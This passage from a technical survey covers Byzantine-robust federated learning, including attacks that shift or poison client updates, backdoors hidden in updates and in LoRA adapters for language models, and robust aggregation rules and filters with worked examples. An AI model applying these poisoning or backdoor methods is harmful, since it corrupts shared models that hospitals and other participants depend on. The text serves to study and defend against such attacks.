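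The attack by Baruch and colleagues exploits the differences between honest updates. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the honest mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the clients it controls. All the malicious clients then send $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that some honest values will probably be further from the mean. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, they need two honest clients with values further out than theirs to form a majority on that side. Baruch and colleagues calculate that this allows a shift of about 1.75 standard deviations. If the honest updates average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the malicious clients all send 0.17. With two honest clients above that value, the median is also 0.17. A single shift of 0.07 would do little harm, but the attacker shifts every parameter in every round.

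On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean, relative to the 59.6% the model reached without an attack. Accuracy fell least under the plain mean, by 28%, because averaging in the values from all the honest clients diluted the malicious ones. The mean is still a poor defence, since one client can control it by sending a very large update. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could use one client for this and the others for the small shifts.

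The same method can hide a backdoor. The attacker trains a backdoored model and then moves any parameter outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image. With 12 of 51 clients malicious, it produced the attacker's label on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images under the three robust rules, but on only 7% under the mean. Normal accuracy fell noticeably, from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6%, although the abstract describes the backdoors as leaving accuracy unharmed. That description fits the simpler task of recognising handwritten digits better, since accuracy there fell by less than one percentage point. Another limitation is that all clients drew their data from the same distribution, which made the spread of honest updates easy to estimate, whereas an intruder could learn less from the clinic's data about what the university hospital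 was going to send.

### Attacks designed for a known aggregation rule

An attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule can calculate how far that particular rule will let it go. Fang and colleagues formulated this as an optimisation problem. For each parameter, they record the direction $s$ in which it would move without an attack, either +1 or −1. The attacker then chooses its updates to push the combined model as far as possible the opposite way:

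$$\max\; \mathbf{s}^{T}(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}')$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the global model without the attack and $\mathbf{w}'$ is the model with it.

To attack the trimmed mean when a parameter is about to rise, the malicious clients send values slightly below the lowest honest one. The server removes as many low values as there are malicious clients, but it also removes an equal number of high values, all of them honest, so the average of the rest is lower than it should be. Krum selects a single client's model, so it requires a different attack. The attacker starts from the last global model, moves every parameter in the wrong direction by an amount $\lambda$, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum would select the result. The other malicious clients send nearly identical models so that this one appears to have close neighbours.

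Fang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. An attacker with full knowledge saw every honest client's model, while one with partial knowledge saw only the models of the clients it controlled. The table shows the share of handwritten digits that a neural network misclassified.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Random values | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
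| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Full knowledge helped the attacker little against Krum but more against the trimmed mean. On images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, though, the error under the trimmed mean rose from 17% to 69% whether or not the attacker had full knowledge. The server even had the number of malicious clients, which it would normally lack, and could set its rule accordingly.

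The random values had almost no effect on digit recognition, but this is weak evidence that accidental faults would be harmless. Fang and colleagues drew the values from the same range as the clients' normal updates, whereas a bug that inverts every image at one hospital could produce updates well outside that range.

These results are consistent with the mathematical guarantees for the rules. The guarantees describe how the error shrinks as clients hold more data, but they leave out constant factors, which can be large enough to ruin a real model. The strongest guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean also assume a simpler type of objective than a neural network's.

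Shejwalkar and Houmansadr put such attacks into a more general form. The attacker computes an average $\bar{u}$ of the honest updates it knows or can imitate, chooses a harmful direction $p$, and sends

$$u_{mal} = \bar{u} + \gamma p$$

with the largest $\gamma$ that will get past the server's rule. If it doesn't know the rule, it keeps its update within a small distance of the honest ones, on the assumption that any robust rule will reject outliers. Their attacker may control any share of the clients below one half. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker could not see the honest updates, the method of Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy by 11.8% and that of Baruch and colleagues by 30.0%. The new attack reduced it by 45.6% when the attacker knew the rule and by 44.5% when it did not, so keeping the rule secret would have given the server hardly any protection.

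The two groups disagree about how well the earlier attack works when the attacker doesn't know the rule. Fang and colleagues found that updates designed for one rule could also work against others, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that the attack has no noticeable effect without knowledge of the rule, and that it performs poorly on data unlike the artificially divided datasets used in the original experiments. An attack's measured strength may therefore depend as much on how the researchers distributed the data as on the attack itself.

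*PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises these earlier attacks for coordinating the malicious clients within a round but not across rounds. If honest training moves a parameter up in one round and down in the next, an attacker who always pushes the opposite way partly cancels its own earlier changes. *PoisonedFL* proposes updates that stay consistent over many rounds.

### Adapters for language models

Suppose the four hospitals want to adapt a large language model to write radiology reports. Sending all its weights in every round would take a lot of bandwidth, so they would probably use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter, so only the adapter passes between clients and server. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes LoRA as the mainstream choice for federated instruction tuning, in which clients jointly train a model to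 follow instructions.

For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA represents the change as the product of two narrow matrices:

$$\Delta W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, a client sends about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the server takes a plain mean of the adapters, one client can still control the mean of each matrix, because the derivation for the ten clients applies to any list of numbers.

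*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which the server checks and averages $A$ and $B$ separately, although only their product changes the model. An attacker can therefore send an $A$ and a $B$ that each look normal but have an abnormal product. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, one honest client might send $a=2$ and $b=1$, and another $a=1$ and $b=2$, so both products are 2. A malicious client then sends $a=2$ and $b=2$. Each number matches one that an honest client sent, but their product is 4. The separate averages are both 1.67, and their product is 2.78. Separate averaging distorts the result even without an attacker, since the two honest clients alone would produce 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 instead of 2.

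In the attack by Dong and colleagues, malicious clients choose $A$ and $B$ so that each looks normal but their product moves the model in a harmful direction. The clients don't need to coordinate or have access to other clients' data. Because the server also checks each layer separately, they can spread small changes over many layers and let them accumulate over many rounds. With a minority of clients malicious, the attack on LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, from 0.83 to 0.71. The model's answers remained fluent and mostly kept their length, but contained more factual errors.

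The corruption that Dong and colleagues call undetectable is hidden only from checks on the individual matrices. In another model, ChatGLM-6B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 21.3 to 70.1, which a server would probably notice if it tested the model's output. The server could also examine the product of the matrices before accepting an update. Dong and colleagues accept that this is mathematically feasible, but say system designers usually avoid it to keep the process simple. Their attack does not apply in the same form when the server reconstructs each client's product and then averages them.

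Small adapters may make some backdoors harder to insert. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a backdoor was noticeably harder to train into an adapter of rank 512 than into one of rank 1,024 or the full model, especially with LLaMA-3.1-8B. The attacker was the server, so the result may not carry over to malicious clients. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reported that poisoned training data reliably inserted backdoors into adapters, although outside federated learning, and cautions against treating small size as protection. Both findings could hold if the difficulty depends on how much the adapter must learn for the backdoor to work. A fixed response to a trigger word might need little capacity, while false medical answers on many subjects might need much more.

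Adapters are easier for the defender to compare because they contain fewer numbers, and clients cannot change the original weights. If the hospitals discover an attack, they can discard the adapter and return to the original model. Discovering an attack is harder than with an X-ray classifier, because a report can be wrong in many ways that no single accuracy figure captures, and almost any phrase could serve as a trigger. Evidence on how well client-side backdoors work in this setting is still limited. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes the subject as underexplored and had to adapt data-poisoning attacks from ordinary training to test that defence.

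## Aggregation rules that limit the influence of bad updates

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far a single client can move the result. The best-known rules are the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum. Below, $n$ is the number of clients that report in a round, and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients among them.

### Four rules on the same numbers

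Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and a Byzantine client sends −100. The honest mean is 1.05, but the mean of all five values is −19.16.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the five values and takes the middle one, 1.0. With an even number of clients, it averages the two middle values. As long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

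The trimmed mean discards the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest values of each parameter and averages the remaining $n-2f$. With $f=1$, the server discards −100 and 1.2, and the other three values average 1.0. It discards the honest value 1.2 because it doesn't know whether an attacker will send a value that is too high or too low. The rule also tolerates any number of Byzantine clients below half, but the server has to choose $f$ beforehand.

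The geometric median treats the whole update as one point in space. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - u_i \rVert$$

For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the result is again 1.0. With several parameters, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change, while the geometric median moves each parameter by a third. The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it in repeated steps. It too needs an honest majority. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes another defence, points out that if honest updates form several clusters, the geometric median can be a compromise that matches no client's direction and slows training.

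Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's whole update. For each update $u_i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of those neighbours. The update with the lowest score wins. In the example, each client has 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours:

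| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| −100 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 20,381.81 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the client with the smallest identifier, so Krum returns 1.0 if the client that sent it is numbered before the client that sent 1.1.

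Counting only near neighbours is essential. If the server scored each update by its distance to all the others, one Byzantine client could send an extreme value that drags the average of all updates far away, and a second, cooperating client could send that average, which would have the lowest possible score. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=4$ it would return exactly 1.05 here.

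Now suppose the Byzantine client sends 0.85 instead of −100:

| Rule | Result with −100 | Result with 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −19.16 | 1.01 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=4$ | 1.05 | 0.96 |

The median stays at 1.0, still 0.05 below the honest mean of 1.05. Krum now selects 0.9 because 0.85 is close to it, and although 0.9 is an honest value, it is a poor estimate. The plain mean is the most accurate of the three. A robust rule protects against large errors, but an attacker can still introduce a small bias and repeat it in every round.

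### How many bad clients each rule tolerates

The guarantees require different numbers of honest clients. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs the most:

| Rule | Condition | Largest $f$ with 4 clients | With 6 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | $n > 2f$ | 1 | 2 | 49 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | $n \ge 2f+3$ | 0 | 1 | 48 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f+3$ | 0 | 0 | 24 |

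The four hospitals could therefore tolerate one intruder with a median but would have no guarantee with Krum. The server could still run Krum, since 4 − 1 − 2 leaves one neighbour to compare each update with. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) warns that a rule may be computable without being guaranteed to resist an attack. With four clients, the median and the trimmed mean give the same result, because both average the two middle values.

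Krum's guarantee also requires the true gradient, the direction that reduces the error fastest, to be long compared with the spread of honest updates around it. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with five clients, one of them an attacker, the gradient must be more than about 4.2 times the typical distance between an honest update and the gradient. Gradients shrink as training nears its end, so the condition becomes harder to satisfy. Clients can reduce the spread by using larger batches. Krum also takes more computation than the median because the server compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 phones in a round, the server makes about 12.5 million comparisons of complete updates.

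When the clients are phones, $n$ and $f$ count only the devices active in the round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a round can include too many Byzantine clients even when their overall share is tolerable. If 20% of all phones are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random, five or more of the ten will be Byzantine in about 3% of rounds. Such a round may not ruin the model, because the damage also depends on what those phones send.

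Federated averaging gives larger datasets more weight, and a server can do the same with a median by taking the value at which the accumulated weight passes one half. A client with more than half the data can then determine the weighted median alone. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) calls this a dictatorship. In a real skin-lesion dataset from six centres, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images. The university hospital in the running example holds exactly half, so one more image would put it in the same position. Equal weights avoid this, but then the clinic's 1,000 images count as much as the university hospital's 10,000.

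### A measure of the remaining error

"Tolerates one bad client" does not say how accurate the result will be. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure called $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. An aggregation rule $F$ has this property if, for any updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

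where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. In words, the squared distance between the output and the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality must hold for every set $S$ because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ means a stronger guarantee.

In the example, the honest values have a variance of 0.0125. The median differs from their mean by 0.05, so its squared error is 0.0025, or 0.2 times the variance. Krum chooses 0.9, which has a squared error of 1.8 times the variance. The plain mean has no finite $\kappa$, since the attacker can make the error arbitrarily large.

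No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose four of five clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the client that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest values have zero variance and the rule must return 0. But the Byzantine client could equally be one of those that sent 0. The honest values are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule receives the same five numbers, so it again returns 0. Its squared error is 0.0625, which is one third of the variance and matches $f/(n-2f)$ for $n = 5$ and $f = 1$.

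The next table compares this limit with values of $\kappa$ that researchers have proved sufficient. The value for Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ comes from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which gave the first proof that this variant is robust. The other values come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | Sufficient $\kappa$ | 5 clients, 1 bad | 100 clients, 1 bad |
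|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| Multi-Krum | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$ | 4.43 | 1.33 |
| Median, geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.11 | 4.08 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8.00 | 6.06 |

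As attackers become rarer, the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ approaches zero, but the median's does not, because a single value can determine the median. Suppose 50 of 100 honest clients send −1 and the other 50 send +1, so that their mean is 0. One Byzantine client that sends +1 moves the median to +1. The trimmed mean discards one value at each end and returns about 0.01. Honest clients with two kinds of patients could produce such a split.

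These are upper bounds, so a lower number in the table doesn't prove that one rule is better than another. Allouah and colleagues described their analysis as tight, meaning tight in order of magnitude. Bareilles and colleagues define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest value that works for a given rule, and show that some of the earlier constants were larger than necessary. For Krum, they reduced the factor slightly, from 6 to about 5.83. With five clients and one attacker, Krum's $\kappa^*$ is between 1 and 7.8. Both groups analyse a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original. In the example with 0.85, that version would have returned 1.0 instead of 0.9.

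### Why longer training does not remove the error

Small errors do not cancel over many rounds if the honest clients' data differ. Suppose four honest clients' data are best fit by parameter values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and each client sends an update that moves the parameter towards its own value, in proportion to the distance. The best compromise is 1.05, where the honest updates cancel out. Now suppose the server takes the median of the updates, and a Byzantine client always sends a large negative update. When the parameter reaches 1.0, the honest updates are −0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.2. With the Byzantine update added, the median is 0, so the parameter stays at 1.0 however many more rounds are run.

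If all four honest clients held the same data, they would all pull towards 1.05 and the median would follow them. The error therefore comes from the combination of an attacker and differences between honest clients. Allouah and colleagues proved a general version for clients that send one gradient per round, computed on all their data:

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

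$\mathcal{L}$ is the honest clients' average error, and its gradient at the final model $\hat{w}$ would be zero if $\hat{w}$ were the best compromise. $G^2$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $C$ depends on the starting model and the shape of the error function. Longer training shrinks $C/T$ but leaves $4\kappa G^2$ unchanged. Some remaining error of this kind is unavoidable, because no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$.

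The guarantee is loose in the small example. With the median's $\kappa$ of 7.11, it allows a squared gradient of up to 0.36, while the actual value at 1.0 is 0.0025. The theorem is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size.

### Averaging over rounds and mixing neighbours

Honest updates differ for two reasons: the clients hold different data, and each round uses a random batch of examples. Momentum reduces the second kind of difference. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients $g_t$ and sends this average instead of the latest gradient:

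$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a common setting, the random part of the variance falls to about 5% of its original value if the batches are independent and the model changes slowly. This brings the honest updates closer together, so a malicious update must be closer to them to avoid standing out. Momentum cannot remove lasting differences between hospitals, because a hospital whose patients are unusual in every round will also have an unusual running average. The corresponding theorem by Allouah and colleagues includes a term proportional to $\kappa G^2$ that remains however long training runs. Clients must also return regularly to build up an average, which hospitals can do but a phone that contributes only once cannot.

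Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, addresses differences between clients' data. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces every update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. In the example with −100, each honest client's four nearest values are the four honest ones, so each honest value and the median become 1.05, and the bias disappears. If the malicious value is 0.85 instead, mixing makes the result worse, because the malicious value is close enough to the honest ones for the server to include it in some of their averages. Three of the five averages become 0.9625, and so does the median.

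If a rule has the coefficient $\kappa$, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

For the median, mixing lowers the bound from 4.08 to 0.41 when one client in 100 is Byzantine, but raises it from 7.11 to 16.2 when one in five is. It lowers the bound only when fewer than about 9% of clients are Byzantine. Mixing can still help above that share, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

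An older method, bucketing, divides the clients into random groups, averages each group, and passes the averages to the robust rule. This also brings honest updates closer together, but a Byzantine client contaminates its group's average. Four hospitals would form two groups of two, so a single Byzantine hospital would contaminate one of the two averages and leave no honest majority. Dang and colleagues conclude that mixing and bucketing only partly compensate for differences in honest data.

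### A trusted dataset at the server

All these rules depend on agreement among the clients. A server with reliable data could instead compute its own update in every round as a reference, ignore client updates that point in the opposite direction, and shorten those that are much longer. Such a defence does not inherently need an honest majority, because Byzantine clients cannot outvote the reference. FLTrust is an example. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025), which proposes a different defence, says FLTrust assumes a small trusted "root dataset" at the server, and lists this among the additional assumptions that provable robustness often depends on.

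It is unclear where the four hospitals would get such a dataset. The contractor has no patients, and the hospitals cannot easily pool their images. They could ask some patients for consent to share their X-rays and pay radiologists to check the labels. This may be feasible for a few hundred images, but someone would have to update the set as scanners and patients change. A public dataset would be cheaper, but its images might come from other scanners or populations, and its maintainers or contributors could have altered it.

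If one hospital supplied all the data used to judge updates, its patients would become the standard for everyone else, so data from the university hospital could make the clinic's honest updates look wrong. If every hospital contributed images, an intruder at the clinic could contribute poisoned ones. The hospitals could reduce both problems by checking every image jointly, but this would require some of the sharing they had hoped to avoid.

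Peer-to-peer learning avoids part of the difficulty because each hospital trusts its own data and can use its own update as the reference. Allouah and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind and note that a central server cannot copy it, since the server has no update known to be reliable. However, a hospital's data come only from its own patients, so it may distrust honest neighbours whose patients are different.

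### What comparisons show

Published results are hard to compare. Raj P V and colleagues report that studies differ in their datasets, how they divide the data, the attacks they test and how they measure success. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of more than 32 attacks and defences, reports that researchers often evaluate defences against data poisoning separately from defences against model poisoning.

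*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library that runs many aggregation rules and attacks under the same conditions. A short example in its code resembles the four hospitals. Three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a Byzantine client sends their mean with the sign reversed. The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which points in roughly the same direction as the honest mean of (4, 5, 6) but is too short a step.

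For full training runs, ByzFL records a defence's highest accuracy under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. This matters because a defence may do well against one attack and badly against another. In a demonstration with ten honest clients, two Byzantine clients and very uneven data, the trimmed mean with clipping and neighbour mixing withstood an optimised version of the small-shift attack by Baruch and colleagues but did worse against two others. The measure is still optimistic because it covers only the attacks the user selected and uses the best round of training, which a server without test data could not identify.

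Allouah and colleagues had used the same kind of worst-case figure in 2023. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and an extremely uneven data split. The five attacks included small shifts, reversed updates, false labels and copying an honest client. Plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy without any attack. The table shows each defence's accuracy under its most damaging attack.

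| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the model trained with Krum alone had learned nothing under its worst attack. Mixing raised the worst-case accuracy of every rule, although it worsens the theoretical bound for four bad clients in 17. It did not help in every case, and under the small-shift attack it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. The highest worst-case accuracy was still 19 percentage points below the accuracy of training without an attack. Some results also varied widely between repetitions, and the bucketed median's 42.8% had a standard deviation of 21 points.

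A weak attack can make plain averaging look like a good defence. In *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), with 40% of the clients malicious, averaging reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST and the geometric median reached about 88%. This probably reflects the attack more than the rules. The comparison was made to support a new method, and it excluded Krum because accuracy could fall to almost zero if Krum selected a malicious client's update.

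Malkani tested eight rules on medical data divided as the institutions hold them, covering heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer data from six regions, and the skin-lesion images from six centres. The benchmark, a single-author preprint, includes 54,214 training runs but uses simple models, so the results may not carry over to large neural networks. Standard attacks can also be poorly suited to small groups. With four or six clients and one attacker, the usual formula for the small-shift attack gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the exact mean and does no harm. Malkani excluded those runs from the averages and added a version with a fixed shift.

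An attack by a hospital also deprives the others of its honest data, so Malkani repeated the training without that hospital as a control. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked under rules that ignore dataset size, the absence of its data accounted for a loss of 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the attack itself for another 2.3 to 3.8. On the heart data, absence accounted for a loss of 15.0 to 19.1 points, and the attack changed the result by at most 2.6. Under rules that gave the dominant skin-lesion centre its full weight, the attack alone lowered the result by 16.1 to 25.1 points. Even a perfect defence against the largest member of a small group of hospitals could therefore leave a much less accurate model, because no aggregation rule can replace the missing patient data.

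## Why a filter cannot fully separate malicious updates from unusual honest ones

Suppose a specialist centre joins the four hospitals. It treats a rare lung disease that the others never see, and one parameter of the shared model helps to recognise that disease. In one round, the four hospitals each send 0 for this parameter because their images give no reason to change it, and the specialist centre sends 10. All five are honest. With equal weights the mean is 2, and the model starts to learn about the disease. The median is 0, and the trimmed mean and Krum also give 0 if the server allows for one Byzantine client. If the same happens in every later round, the model never learns to recognise the disease.

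If an intruder had sent the 10, then 0 would have been the right result. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so a rule that uses only those numbers cannot be right in both cases. Choosing correctly requires more information about either the disease or the centre.

### Filters by distance and by behaviour

In a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, Raynal and Troncoso examine how much a filter needs to know to tell malicious updates from unusual honest ones. The filters they analyse give each update $\theta$ a score $R$ and accept the update if the score is below a threshold $\delta$. Ideally, the score would be the largest error the updated model could make on any input. Nobody can test every possible input, so real filters use a substitute.

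Distance-based filters measure how far the update is from a reference $\theta^*$:

$$R(\theta) = \Delta(\theta, \theta^*)$$

In Multi-Krum, the reference depends on the other clients' updates. RoFL limits the length of each update, so its reference is zero. Clients prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit. In self-centred clipping, a peer-to-peer method, each participant uses its own update as the reference and shortens distant updates instead of rejecting them.

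Behaviour-based filters test what the update does to the model:

$$R(\theta) = \pi(\theta) - \pi(\theta^*)$$

Here $\pi$ could be the error rate on some test images. The ERR filter compares the model's error rate with and without each update, and rejects the updates that raise it most. RD-SVM compares an update's loss on test data with the loss of the participant's current model.

Raynal and Troncoso then compare their game of telling a benign update from a malicious one with a second game. In the second game, a participant must use only its own data to build a model whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. They define a participant's learning potential as the gap between what it can achieve alone and what it could achieve with everyone's data. The clinic with 1,000 images has a large learning potential, and the university hospital probably has a smaller one.

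### The theorem for distance filters

The theorem states that a participant whose distance filter always recognises malicious updates can also win the learning game for every $\epsilon$. The filter's reference, distance measure and threshold must put every benign update inside the threshold and every malicious one outside it. The participant could therefore generate updates itself, keep those the filter accepts, and build a good model from them. The search might take impractically long, but in principle the participant would have nothing to learn from anyone else.

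The published proof is a sketch, and two of its steps are open to question. First, it equates recognising harmful updates with recognising useful ones, but an update of zero is neither harmful nor useful. Second, the participant can use information about other clients' updates in the first game but not in the learning game. A server that used a hundred honest updates as its reference might judge well because of the information in those updates, which would not show that it could have learned alone. The argument is most convincing for a participant that judges updates by its own data.

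An attacker can get past an imperfect filter by keeping each update below the threshold and repeating the attack over many rounds. Suppose the attacker wants to move the model 20 units and can move it one unit per round. The attack then takes 20 rounds. Halving the threshold would double that number, but it would also limit honest clients to smaller updates.

Raynal and Troncoso tested this on the MNIST digits with 18 honest users and two attackers. The attackers used the overriding update, which cancels what the others send, to push all the model's parameters towards zero. When the users held different digits, they learned nothing in 50 rounds under any of the three distance filters, and under Multi-Krum the attackers eventually took control of the model. When all users held similar data, they did learn, and the attack advanced more slowly. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes another aggregation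 rule, reports a similar dependence on the data. With three of ten clients malicious and very uneven data, the other robust rules in its comparison often did no better than random guessing in the worst case.

Varying the threshold of self-centred clipping showed the trade-off directly:

| Threshold $\delta$ | Training without an attack, 50 rounds | Under attack, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accuracy does not improve | The model moves very slowly towards the attackers' target |
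| 1 | Accuracy improves but falls short of its best | The attackers gain partial influence |
| 5 | Accuracy improves quickly | The attackers gain almost complete control |

A threshold that adapts to the spread of the updates did not solve the problem, because the attackers could widen the spread on purpose, which nearly tripled the threshold.

In the medical experiment, Raynal and Troncoso divided 614 records from a standard diabetes dataset among ten users, two of them malicious. Under all three filters, the models ended up predicting "no diabetes" for every patient. The filters still seemed to have worked, because the error rate settled at 32%, the same as the best result in the study whose set-up Raynal and Troncoso copied. The error rate was that low only because 68% of the people in the test data did not have the disease.

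The all-zero target explains this outcome. When all of a network's weights are zero, its hidden units output zero for every input, and further training changes only the constant at the end, which settles on the more common answer. The experiment shows how misleading an error rate can be, but it is less clear how much of the failure the attack caused, because the result was compared with the older study's 32%, and a model that always predicts "no" would also have scored 32%. A run without attackers, with the predictions shown for each patient, would show how much the attack contributed.

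A similar doubt applies to a driving experiment with one attacker among 11 vehicles. Under Multi-Krum and RoFL, the final model always predicted a steering angle of zero. The error was more than twice the original study's, but Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 rounds instead of 3,000.

### Behaviour filters and local knowledge

A hospital can test updates on its own images, but those images may not represent all the patients the model will meet. The second theorem says that a participant's ability to judge updates by their behaviour is proportional to its ability to learn alone. The proof relies on a standard result. Suppose that for every possible model, the loss on the participant's data $S$ is within $\epsilon$ of the loss on the whole population $D$. Let $m$ be the model with the lowest loss on $S$, and $m^*$ the best model for the population. Then

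$$L_D(m) \le L_S(m) + \epsilon \le L_S(m^*) + \epsilon \le L_D(m^*) + 2\epsilon$$

Data good enough to judge any model are therefore good enough to train a nearly optimal one. If a participant could learn a great deal from another's data, its own data must lack something, and it will judge updates badly in that area. Calling the abilities to judge and to train "proportional" seems too strong, since the proof sketch shows only that both improve as the data become more representative.

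In the experiment, Raynal and Troncoso gave nine users between 5% and 15% of the MNIST training images each and varied what the tenth user knew. With a random 10% of the images, the tenth user accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under ERR. When this user had seen only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. The results were similar when a server judged the updates.

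All ten users in this test were honest. An update counted as harmful if it scored above the threshold on the complete dataset, so many of the "harmful" updates may have been only slightly worse than the benign ones. An update that ruined the model would be easier to recognise than these, though a deliberate backdoor could be harder.

The theorem also ignores that judging an update can take less data than training a model. Its inequality requires accurate estimates for every possible model, but a filter has to judge only the updates that arrive. About 400 random test images are enough to estimate one model's accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, but probably too few to train a good X-ray network from scratch. A hospital with 400 images could therefore catch large losses of accuracy and still have much to learn from the other hospitals. This doesn't help the specialist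 centre, however. If none of the 400 images shows the rare disease, the test can't measure the benefit of the centre's update, and any slight loss on ordinary images would count against it.

### Limiting damage without identifying anyone

Both theorems concern whether the server can tell malicious updates from honest ones, whereas the bounds on robust aggregation don't require it to. The theorems and the bounds are compatible because a good aggregation rule limits manipulation but cannot eliminate it. In the opening example, the median stays within the range of the honest values, as guaranteed, but the model still misses the disease.

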